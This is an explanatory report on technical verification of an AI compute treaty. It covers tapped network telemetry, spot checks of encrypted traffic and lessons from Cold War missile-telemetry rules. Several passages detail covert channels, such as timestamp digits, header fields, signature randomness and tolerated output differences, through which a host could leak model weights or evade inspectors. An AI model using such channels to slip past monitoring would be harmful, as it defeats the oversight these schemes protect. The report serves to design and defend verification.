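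Designing new chips for verification would also be slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years from specification to use across a cluster. Only a few companies could supply such chips, and a treaty can't easily depend on one company's supply chain. An open design would reduce that dependence but take even longer, because states would have to agree on it.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a shared chip by using passive optical splitters, which divert part of the light in a fiber. A splitter has no processor or software, so there is very little in it to distrust. For traffic records, the arrangement would work like this:

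1. A splitter on the monitored cable gives the inspector's tap a copy of the traffic. The host keeps its own copy.
2. The tap runs an agreed program on the traffic and sends the result to the inspector over a single fiber.
3. A splitter on that fiber gives the host a copy of every bit the tap sends. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the host from interfering with the inspector's copy.
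4. The host runs the same program on its own computer and compares the results.

If the tap has a hidden function that adds anything to the report, the two results won't match. The inspector therefore needs to trust only its own tap, and the host needs to trust only its own computer.

The tap could still send a hidden message by varying the timing or brightness of its light pulses while keeping every bit correct. Cankaya and colleagues therefore pass the report through a host-owned device that resends the bits on a regular schedule. The inspector has another splitter after that device to check that the bits haven't changed.

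This arrangement was designed for hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data center. It should also work for flow summaries, but the host's results have to match the tap's bit for bit, and timestamps make that difficult. If the records give start times in nanoseconds and the two clocks can differ by a microsecond, the host can't check the last three digits. The tap could use those digits to hide about 10 bits in each record. On a full 400-gigabit link carrying 1,250 40-megabyte transfers each second, that is 12.5 kilobits a second. The tap can't read the encrypted payloads, so it couldn't leak the weights this way, but it could leak the packet-level detail that the clause was meant to withhold. If the records gave times to the nearest millisecond, the tap would have a choice of timestamp in only one or two records per thousand.

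The host can also hide messages in header fields that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers and the starting sequence numbers of TCP connections. This matters most on outside connections, where the host could use those fields to send out the results of secret work. Cankaya and colleagues would have a device called an active warden overwrite the fields with random numbers. Fixed values would be simpler but less secure, because attackers who can predict these numbers can hijack connections.

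If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them bit by bit. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is random.

### Simmons and the bits hidden in a signature

If the tap or NIC signs its report, the host can't recompute the signature, because it doesn't have the private key. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered the danger of this in the late 1970s.

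*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Equipment at the silos would send signed messages. The Soviet Union had to be able to check that the messages were authentic, and the United States had to be unable to forge them.

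The United States also needed to read the messages, to be sure they contained nothing else. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) calls this combination "authentication without secrecy" and traces it to work on verifying a nuclear test ban. In one version, the monitoring equipment encrypts each message with a secret key, and the host has a different key that can only decrypt. The host can read each message before passing it on, and the inspector knows that the host couldn't have written it.

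Simmons showed how to cheat with a slightly different system. Suppose the equipment secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The host decrypts a message, reads "missile present" and finds nothing wrong. But the inspector can work out which key the equipment used and learn one extra bit, 0 for the first key or 1 for the second. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so ten messages could reveal a silo's position. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that this knowledge could have helped the Soviet Union plan a first strike.

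ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story from an account that Simmons wrote about 20 years after the events. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the plan, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than the flaw. A reader of the blog doubts a part of the background that doesn't affect the cryptography. The reader suggests that the SALT II treaty may not have required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and that Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile.

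Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel and found that digital signatures have plenty of room for one. He examined two signature schemes in which a signed message is three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message and another third provides the authentication. The last third is effectively spare, because the signer picks a random number for each signature and every choice gives a different valid signature. A signer who picks the number deliberately can hide a message as long as the visible one.

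Another mathematician broke one of the two schemes within a week of Simmons's talk. The other, ElGamal, is closely related to the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). In *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994), Simmons reported that DSA could carry hidden messages too. By 1998, he estimated that the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

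The receiver needs a copy of the signing key to read that much. Anderson and colleagues describe a slower method that doesn't require one, in which the signer tries random numbers until part of the signature matches the message. Hiding ten bits takes about a thousand tries, which is almost no computation for a modern chip.

In an AI data center, NICs that sign records would be a greater danger than taps. A NIC that encrypts traffic handles the data before encryption, so a hidden function in the NIC could read the weights. If 100,000 NICs each signed one record a minute and hid 25 bytes in each signature, they could leak 3.6 gigabytes a day, or the 810-gigabyte model from the previous section in 225 days. These records would look normal, unlike records with altered fields.

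### Choosing a signature scheme and a record format

The simplest protection is to sign less often. Each NIC could collect its records for a day and arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The NIC signs that last hash, which commits it to all 1,440 records. If the inspector asks for one record, the host provides it with 11 other hashes (352 bytes), and the inspector can check the record against the signature without seeing the rest. With one signature per NIC per day, stealing the same model would take almost 890 years.

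The treaty could also require a scheme with only one valid signature for each record. RSA, an older and widely used system, has this property when it adds fixed padding to the hash. The host can use the public key to check that the device produced the one valid signature. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, doesn't have this property. Ed25519, another popular scheme, requires the device to calculate its "random" number from the message and the private key, but the host can't check that the device did so without having the private key.

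The host also has to check the numbers a signature scheme is built on. Anderson and colleagues found that ElGamal signatures using a prime number suggested in the DSA standard would have a hidden channel of over 160 bits that anyone could read after a large but feasible calculation. DSA itself avoids this channel by working in a smaller mathematical group.

If a scheme needs random numbers, the host can help choose them. Desmedt (1988) proposed this for treaty monitoring in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*. The signer commits to a random number, the host supplies another, and the signature has to use their product. The host also alters the signature slightly before passing it on, while keeping it valid. Cankaya and colleagues use much the same idea for header fields. Desmedt acknowledged that his method works only on digital data, so messages hidden in the timing of a signal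 need a separate remedy.

An inspector who holds the only signing key could also invent a record of a violation by the host and show it to other governments. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposed chaining together two or more authentication systems, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. A forgery would then need the cooperation of every party, and an outside arbiter could rely on the records. In a data center, a module from the inspector and a module from the host could both sign each record. But Simmons assumed that the sensor itself was trustworthy. If it produced a false count, both modules could still sign it.

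The format of the records matters as much as the signature, because any choice the format allows can be used to hide data. Spare bytes, optional fields and free-text comments can all carry hidden data, and so can the order of the records. 1,000 records can be arranged in so many ways that their order alone could hide about 8,500 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. The treaty should therefore fix the order of the records, the length and rounding of every field, and the value of any padding.

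*Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) describes one such format. It turns each reading into a record by fixed rules, puts each day's records in one file with a Merkle tree, and registers the file's hash with outside timestamp services. It's an individual proposal for small devices, not an internet standard, but a treaty annex could follow a similar outline.

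### Research and prototypes

A host could answer questions about its committed records without revealing them. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early software prototype that does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Each router regularly publishes a hash of its flow records. The operator combines the records from all the routers, proves that it combined them correctly, and provides a proof with each answer it gives about them.

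An and colleagues give examples from internet service, such as proving that 90% of connections met a promised speed. In a treaty, the host could use the same method to prove that no pod had sent more than 50 gigabytes in any hour. The inspector could then check a threshold flag without seeing the total. Generating the proofs is still slow, though the operator can do it later on other machines. The method also catches only changes made after the routers record the traffic, so it would have to be combined with attested devices or taps to check that the original records are accurate.

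The splitter design is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the packet processing in Python at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than the 100-gigabit links they want to monitor. They argue that 100 gigabits a second is achievable because other researchers have built wardens that clean up traffic at that speed. But those wardens served a single owner, and nobody has yet tested the full design, with two sides that distrust each other, on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept for their larger system to take about three years.

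Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean made prototypes with physical taps in 2025, and that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, did so in 2026. Amodo also built a bandwidth limiter that runs on SmartNICs and restricts the traffic of a single tray of servers.

Two larger projects are under way, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo is fitting a rack of NVIDIA H200s with taps and with equipment that repeats some of the computations to check them. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring, has the final say over the tests, and publishes the results even when a mechanism fails. The article describes these plans but gives no results from either project, such as how often the red team has got past a tap or an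 attested device.

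## Is metadata enough without spot checks on the encrypted content?

Accurate traffic metadata can still fit a false declaration. The records could look the same if the servers were running an unapproved model, or if some of the packets contained the results of secret work. An inspector who can't read the payloads can't rule out either.

A sender could also hide a message in header fields that it can fill freely, and an inspector might record the message without noticing it.

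### Commit and challenge

The main proposed answer is commit and challenge, in which inspectors test random samples of the content without reading them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the steps:

1. A tap copies the traffic, divides it into groups of packets and computes a hash of the payloads in each group. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
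2. The host keeps the original data and a list showing which hashes belong to which jobs.
3. At any later date, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The host feeds the original data for those hashes into a sealed facility, a small group of computers inside the data center whose connections both sides control.
5. The computers hash the data again. A match shows that the host has supplied the data that crossed the cable, because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible.
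6. The computers repeat the declared work, compare the output with the original and check it against the treaty's rules.
7. The facility reports a result in an agreed form. If nothing is wrong, this may be just a list of the hashes it checked.

The same tap could also serve a metadata clause. In earlier research on taps, Cankaya proposed a log that contains readable headers next to payload hashes.

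In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet contains one token of an answer. If the first answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge to that hash, the host has to supply both prompts and both answers, and the facility has to reproduce the same 150 packets exactly. Covering more packets with each hash reduces the number of hashes to store but adds work to each challenge.

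Hashing very small groups of packets is also unsafe for the host. A hash can't be reversed, but an inspector could guess the content, hash the guess and look for a match. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspector would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

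The sealed facility has to satisfy two governments that don't trust each other's computers. Cankaya would put at least three separate clusters in it, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and no result leaves until their outputs match. Fast AI chips are too complex to trust fully. A much simpler device therefore gives them the inputs but withholds the output the host claims to have produced, so they can't pass the test by copying it.

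The facility might be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center. But it would need stricter protection, because machines controlled by the inspector would handle the host's weights and customer data. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. CIVET, a system for examining warheads, analyzes sensitive detector readings on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

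A host that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the challenge. A mismatch in the repeated computation is harder to interpret, because the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. Exact repetition is also difficult because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the output slightly. Cankaya argues that the host can solve this by recording the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

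Baker and colleagues are less confident, and count the analysis of tapped data among the problems that still need work.

### How many checks are enough?

Spot checks are practical because a small random sample can reveal a low rate of cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false, a random check lands on an accurate record with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all do so with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

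Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of the records are false and an inspector checks 3,200 of them. Since 0.999 to the power of 3,200 is about 0.04, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so 3,200 checks work about as well on a trillion records as on a million.

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
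|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Almost 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A host that keeps cheating is also more likely to be caught the longer it continues. With 3,200 checks a month, a host that falsified 0.01% of its records would have a 27% chance of being caught in the first month and a 98% chance of being caught within a year.

These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If the sealed facility recognized only half of the false records it examined, the 96% chance of detection in the main example would fall to 80%. The inspector must also choose a sample the host can't predict, after the host has committed to the records. The records have to be complete too, since data sent over an untapped cable has no hash to challenge.

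The formula's biggest weakness for an AI treaty is that p is a share of records, not of computing power. The two shares may be close for ordinary chatbot service. If a host misused 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips and this falsified 5% of the records, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it. But a hidden training run could occupy thousands of chips for weeks and send almost nothing out of the building. If it accounted for 50 records out of a billion, 3,200 checks would have less than a 0.02% chance of finding any of them.

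Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips' time as well as their traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect repeated checks to show that the declared work would have left the chips no time for anything else. This method works best at a busy site. If the host says that half its chips were idle, inspectors need other evidence, such as power readings.

Baker and colleagues point out that random sampling would also work badly if a host presented segments of several training runs as one continuous run. Nearly every segment would pass, and only the few places where segments joined would look wrong. They suggest running a test that takes little compute on every segment, in addition to thorough tests on a sample.

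Technical faults can also cause false alarms. If faults made one record in 10,000 from an honest host fail its check, 27% of rounds with 3,200 checks would produce at least one false alarm. Cankaya worries that a cheating host could pass off real violations as faults, and that an inspector who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. He wants the two sides to test how often faults occur and agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

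If the samples are small, the host might eventually be able to replace the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs. Each proof would show, without revealing the weights, that the declared model gave the recorded answer. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a computation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one chip about 30 days, or 30 chips about one day. But leading models are far larger, and these proofs don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

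### The Secure Gateway Device

The splitters and jointly chosen random numbers from the previous section are part of a larger design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026. Their Secure Gateway Device applies commit and challenge to everything entering or leaving a data center. It sits just inside the point where the facility decrypts outside traffic, where it hashes the payloads for later checks and normalizes the headers by overwriting the fields that could carry hidden messages.

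The random numbers go into fields that have to be unpredictable, and the device sets padding to zeros. A table of the original and replacement port numbers lets replies reach the right program. The device also holds packets briefly, for 10 milliseconds in one example, and releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.

The Gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret job from getting out, assuming guards and sensors have closed every other route. It can't stop the host from running the job. Containing the results is a sensible goal for a data center that serves outside users, but less so if the host could use them inside the building.

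Even with normalized headers, the answers could contain hidden information. If the sealed facility accepts small differences between the original output and the repeated one, a host could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that it could hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the host controls every answer and runs the cluster at full capacity. They estimate that a host could hide only about one kilobit a day by faking equipment failures. Repeating the original computation exactly would remove most of the risk from data hidden in answers.

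The Gateway would also erase some of the evidence that a cleartext-header clause is supposed to preserve:

| Part of the traffic | Use to an inspector with metadata | Effect of the Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Port numbers | Help separate one connection from another | Random numbers replace those the sender chose |
| Timing | Shows bursts and pauses | Packets leave on a fixed schedule |
| Packets per connection | Show which connections are busy | The number in each time window may be fixed |

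Network addresses would still be useful, because packets can't be delivered without them. But an inspector who measured traffic outside the Gateway might see steady traffic whether the servers were busy or idle.

The simplest way around this is to record the headers on the inner side of the Gateway, before it changes them. Any message hidden in the headers would then reach the inspector's log but not the host's partner outside. The clause would have to say where the recording takes place and allow the Gateway to change the headers afterward, because a ban on all header changes would ban the Gateway too.

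The conflict is smaller inside the data center. Holding and rewriting packets there would slow exchanges between accelerators, so Cankaya expects such devices to work better at the boundary. The internal headers could stay as the host wrote them, and information hidden in them would matter less as long as the Gateway controlled what left the building.

### Hashing traffic that is already encrypted

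A tap at the data center's boundary may have only encrypted bytes to hash. Accounts differ on how often this would happen. Cankaya reports that operators often decrypt users' traffic before it reaches the data center, while his later paper with colleagues assumes that traffic arrives encrypted. If a treaty gave the host a right to encrypt, inspectors should expect encrypted traffic.

The hash still commits the host to what it sent. To make a sample readable later, the host needs the session key, a temporary key that protects one connection. It can save this key with the original data and give both to the sealed facility after the connection ends, when the key no longer protects live traffic.

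Saving keys creates a risk, because anyone who stole the keys and a recording of the traffic could read old conversations. Operators often discard session keys to prevent this. A host that chose its keys freely could also hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest the two sides could generate the keys together, the same way they would generate the random header values.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) could make later decryption impossible. A TEE is a protected area of a chip that hides data and keys even from the machine's operator. Cankaya warns that if a TEE creates a session key and then erases it, neither the host nor the chip's manufacturer can recover the key. The inspector would then have a valid hash of data that nobody could read.

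There are several ways to avoid this, each with a serious drawback:

- The host could leave the tapped links unencrypted, which gives up the TEE's protection against a dishonest operator on those links.
- An active tap could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passed. Cankaya expects this to be more complex and probably slower.
- The TEE could run the inspection program itself. Both governments would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
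- The chips could release their keys to a few computers under the host's supervision. Baker and colleagues suggest this where the hardware allows it, and otherwise would have hosts turn off the encryption feature in normal operation.

China would find it difficult to trust the manufacturer if the chips came from an American company. The technology may also be insecure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

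### How much accelerator traffic is encrypted in late 2026?

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every internal connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. StorageReview describes it as the first NVIDIA product to extend this protection to an entire rack. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are now in full production.

NVIDIA also extended its confidential computing service on October 21 to developers who rent whole physical servers from other companies, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The service protects their models and data while they run sensitive work. This could complicate a treaty if the developer were foreign, because the host state might have no legal way to make the developer save or hand over its keys.

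When Cankaya surveyed the field in April, other chip makers still did not encrypt the connections between accelerators. This was true of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and the chips from Cerebras and Groq. There seem to be no public figures on how many operators have since turned encryption on.

Encryption can slow the chips down, which gives some operators a reason to leave it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured an 11% to 18% loss of bandwidth for large transfers on four of NVIDIA's previous-generation B200 chips. Small writes between chips took about four times as long.

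Much of this encryption covers links inside a rack, which an ordinary network tap couldn't reach anyway. The traffic between racks and to storage matters more for inspections. Cankaya thought efficient encryption for direct transfers between machines would need at least the Rubin generation of chips. Those chips now exist, so a treaty negotiated in the next few years should assume that hosts will be able to encrypt this traffic with keys they themselves can't see.

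### Cost and intrusion

The taps cost about the same whether or not they hash the payloads. Cankaya estimates that the boundary would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. This hardware would handle 100 times the traffic he expects from a site with 200,000 GPUs. Its cost is just under 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

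Spot checks add the cost of storing the original data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs could send out 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. The estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes 200 bytes stored for every token and no compression. They still put the storage cost below 1% of the data center's cost.

| Arrangement | Hardware cost as a share of the facility | What the host has to keep |
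|---|---|---|
| Metadata from the host's own devices | Very little | Traffic records |
| Metadata from boundary taps | Under 0.01% | Traffic records |
| Boundary taps with spot checks | Under 0.01% for taps, under 1% for storage, plus the sealed facility | All traffic in and out, with any session keys |
| Taps on the storage network | About 0.3–0.5% | Data that the host can match to the hashes |
| Sampling taps between accelerators | About 0.2–1.5% | Enough information to repeat the sampled work |

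The percentages for taps cover only the cost of parts. They leave out guards, inspections and the physical work of making sure no cable bypasses a tap, any of which could cost more than the electronics. A metadata clause that relied on taps would need that security as well.

Spot checks could tell the inspector less about the host's business than detailed metadata would. Flow records can reveal a model's size and how the host trains it. An inspector who receives only hashes learns whether the samples passed and, if each hash covers a fixed number of packets, roughly how much traffic there was.

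Spot checks are more intrusive for users than metadata alone. Cankaya notes that most privacy-focused AI services protect their customers by not logging conversations and erasing data immediately. They couldn't do this if the host had to keep every prompt and answer for a possible inspection.

A short retention period would reduce the problem. If inspectors had to choose their samples within a week, the host could then delete the rest, and the archive would shrink from 1,260 petabytes to about 24. But inspectors would lose the ability to re-examine old traffic with better software, which Cankaya considers one of the scheme's main strengths. If the host had to keep old traffic, a cheating host would have to anticipate every test that someone might invent later.

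### Should metadata come first?

The best argument for starting with metadata alone is that states could do it much sooner. Byte counts and flow records don't require a sealed facility, exact repetition of AI computations or an archive of users' conversations. They would be enough to check a simple limit on traffic at a site that only serves users. Inspectors and hosts would also gain experience with seals, access to the building and disputes over faulty equipment before anyone had to hand over model weights, even to a sealed facility.

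Cankaya also recommends building the tap system in stages, although his taps would hash the content from the beginning. He would start at the boundary, add the storage network over several months to a year, and spend several years extending the system to the links between accelerators. Making the equipment is the slow part. His design uses one optical switch for every 256 accelerators, so the world's computing power, which he puts at the equivalent of 15 million H100s, would need nearly 59,000 switches, compared with the roughly 10,000 that manufacturers made in 2023.

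But Cankaya doesn't think that broad measures, such as a model's total training computation or the split between training and serving, would be enough to stop secret development or use. The rules he has in mind would allow only approved models, ban certain uses or require models to reason in a form people can read, and metadata can't show whether a host is following any of them. Even for a limit on training, the evidence may get weaker as more accelerators fit into one rack. Cankaya expects that a single NVL576, a larger system NVIDIA is planning, could train a model comparable to the leading ones of early 2026. The gradients would stay inside the rack and never cross a network tap. Spot checks at the boundary could still make it hard to get the finished model out.

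Starting with metadata alone could also make it harder to add spot checks later. Once a host had a treaty right to encrypt everything, it might build its data centers around TEEs and refuse to change them. Even if it agreed to spot checks, inspectors couldn't test traffic from the earlier years unless someone had recorded the hashes and kept the data and keys.

A metadata clause therefore seems reasonable as a first stage for a narrow rule, such as a ban on large training runs at sites declared for serving. The clause would be a poor basis for a rule about which models a host may run. In either case, the taps could hash payloads from the first day at little extra cost, even if the sealed facility wasn't ready. The host would also have to save its session keys from that day and avoid chips that won't release them.

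## What happened when arms treaties regulated encrypted telemetry?

Washington and Moscow have negotiated three times over the encryption of telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The resulting treaties, SALT II (1979), START I (1991) and New START (2010), limited long-range nuclear missiles and included rules on telemetry. These rules changed a great deal between treaties, partly because the first version led to years of accusations.

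### What telemetry could show

Engineers use telemetry to find out how a missile test went, and the other side listened in to learn about the missile. John Pike and Jonathan Rich of the Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1984 that a missile usually sent 40 to 60 channels of data, including speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. By combining channels, American analysts could work out a Soviet missile's launch weight and its throw-weight, roughly the weight it can carry toward its targets.

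The calculation divides an engine's force by the acceleration it produces, which gives the mass being pushed. Suppose the last section of a missile, which aims and releases the warheads, has an engine that pushes with a steady force of 10,000 newtons. If telemetry shows an acceleration of 4 meters per second squared, the mass is 10,000 ÷ 4, or 2,500 kilograms. If the acceleration then jumps to 4.8, the mass has dropped to about 2,080 kilograms, so the missile has released an object of about 420 kilograms, probably a dummy warhead.

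SALT II made such figures important because it allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile could count as new if its launch weight or throw-weight, which satellite photographs don't show, differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type.

Telemetry also contained secrets that the treaty didn't cover, such as a missile's accuracy, and both countries encrypted some of it. Sometimes they stored measurements in a capsule and recovered it after the flight, leaving the other side nothing to intercept.

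### SALT II and the word "impedes"

SALT II let each side choose how to transmit telemetry, including by encrypting it. But neither could deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

The CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, but the Carter administration decided against one because it would also have applied to American tests. American negotiators hesitated to discuss telemetry in detail because the Soviets might learn what the United States could intercept. The Soviets suspected that the United States was after military secrets. *SALT Shakers*, a press article from the Reagan years, also attributes the vague wording to both sides' wish to keep encrypting and to American secrecy about intelligence.

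Before the treaty was signed, the Soviets heavily encrypted the telemetry from SS-18 missile tests on July 29 and December 21, 1978, including data that would have helped the United States calculate throw-weight. US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the July test with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on December 23. Vance reported that day, in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, that Gromyko "did not contradict" his statement that such encryption would impede verification even under the Soviets' own wording. The Soviet ambassador also accepted a note from Vance that made the same point about both tests.

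None of this went into the treaty. An accompanying staff report acknowledged that the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when a loss of telemetry would impede verification. In practice, the country conducting a test decided what it could encrypt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

Paul Warnke and some other American negotiators were comfortable with this because they expected to settle disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints. A critic of the treaty interviewed for the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called the American concession a "Catch 22". The wording did create a trap, because to prove that a scrambled channel had impeded verification, the United States would have needed to know what was on it or reveal which channels it relied on.

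The Soviets reportedly encrypted much more of their telemetry from 1981, with estimates ranging from 30% to 98%. The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1983, and the Soviets replied that their encryption didn't impede verification. According to officials who spoke privately to Pike and Rich, the Soviets also offered to discuss the subject if the United States would say which channels it needed. The United States answered that the Soviets already knew which ones.

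Reagan (1984) then told Congress that Soviet encryption violated SALT II. The United States had never ratified the treaty and had announced in 1981 that it wouldn't, so his administration said the encryption breached a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterward. Reagan (1985) repeated the charge and said the Soviets had given no satisfactory explanation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he abandoned SALT II in 1986 and gave encrypted telemetry as one of his reasons.

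Pike and Rich thought the American charge was probably justified, but wanted the United States to name the channels. If the Soviets were already blocking them, naming them would reveal little. They didn't consider the encryption a serious military threat, because radars, satellites, ships and planes also monitored the tests, and most of the treaty's limits could be checked without telemetry.

### START I: readable unless an exception applies

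START I reversed the earlier rule that the side monitoring a missile test had to show it needed a particular channel. Article X, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, required the testing side to broadcast all the measurements its missile made on board. It banned any activity that denied "full access" to them, and listed encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams and recoverable capsules as examples.

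The testing side also had to hand over recordings. The treaty's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* set a deadline of 65 days after each test for three things:

- **Tapes** of everything the missile had broadcast, with a summary of each tape and an explanation, where possible, of any gaps.
- **Interpretive data**, which explained how to read the tapes. This included the number of bits in each word, the position of each measurement and any compression method. For measurements of acceleration and of the separation of stages and warheads, it also included the names and the formulas for converting the numbers into physical units.
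- **An acceleration profile** of the missile, with at least five readings a second and a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared, if the testing side could achieve that.

START I let the testing side choose what to measure, so it could have left out a sensor whose data it didn't want to share. The acceleration profile closed this loophole. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a side that had made no relevant measurements would still have had to supply a profile based on engineering estimates.

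The protocol also covered the machines needed to play the tapes. Each side had to demonstrate its equipment and let the other acquire it. In a later annex, the list of equipment Russia was to supply included two tape recorders and a demodulator, and the American list included a Panasonic video cassette recorder. The supplier also had to install the equipment, and provide training and spare parts on request. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain and expect an explanation or a new copy within 30 days.

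The main exceptions concerned reentry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The tapes had to include whatever a reentry vehicle broadcast, but the testing side didn't have to explain how to decode it. Each side could also use capsules or encryption in up to 11 tests a year, and a test with both counted twice. Capsules were normally allowed only for the part of reentry when hot, charged gas around the vehicle blocks radio signals. Encryption was allowed only in tests of missile types no longer in service and in two tests a year of one current type. It could cover only signals from the front section after it had separated from the rest of the missile.

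A host might have tried to exploit these exceptions by sending data about the missile's stages through a reentry vehicle's transmitter. Article X specifically banned that.

The recipient could check the tapes against its own recordings of the broadcast, so it was risky for the supplier to hand over altered ones. An annex to the protocol allowed only the side that had supplied the data to make it public, although officials who needed the data for treaty work could see it.

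The two sides could adjust technical rules, such as the original 50-day deadline for the tapes, in a joint commission without amending the treaty. START I ran for its full 15 years and expired in December 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts agree that the telemetry helped each side better understand the other's missiles, which may have prevented some worst-case assumptions.

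### New START: up to five launches a year

Russia resisted similar rules in the next treaty. It was developing new missiles, while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so equal rules would have revealed more about Russia's forces. The two countries compromised by agreeing to exchange telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year for each side.

The US government could accept less telemetry because New START limited different things than START I. It had no limit on throw-weight, and it counted warheads differently. START I counted every missile of a type as carrying the same number of warheads, and flight tests helped establish that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which inspectors could check at the base. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said the United States didn't need telemetry to verify Russian compliance, and the two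 sides kept exchanging some of it mainly to build confidence.

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains how the two sides exchanged telemetry. Before a launch, each side decided whether it might want to share the telemetry. If so, it couldn't encrypt the relevant signals, and it had to announce the radio frequencies so that the other side could make its own recording. On any other launch, it could encrypt everything. Early each year, a joint commission reviewed the previous year's launches, and the two sides agreed on how many launches each would share data from. Each side then chose which of its own launches to include.

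| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | All, with limited exceptions | An agreed number, up to five a year for each side |
| Who chose them | Nobody, apart from the choice of exceptions | The launching side |
| Encryption | Only under the exceptions | Allowed on any launch not offered for exchange |
| Reentry vehicle data | On the tapes, but without decoding instructions | Excluded |
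| Explanation of the data | Format, plus names and conversion formulas for key measurements | Format only |
| Acceleration profile | Required | Not required |
| Delivery | Within 65 days of the test | Up to about 16 months after the launch, or later if the commission was slow |

START I let a side refer back to the interpretive data from an earlier test, but New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information* required a complete set for each shared launch. However, the set no longer had to include the names of the measurements, so a recipient could recover the exact stream of numbers the missile had produced and still have to work out which of them were accelerations.

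Critics in the United States complained that Russia could share data from uninformative tests of old missiles and encrypt data from tests of its new ones. The treaty text did allow this. At the commission's annual discussion, the other side could ask for data from particular launches but could not require it.

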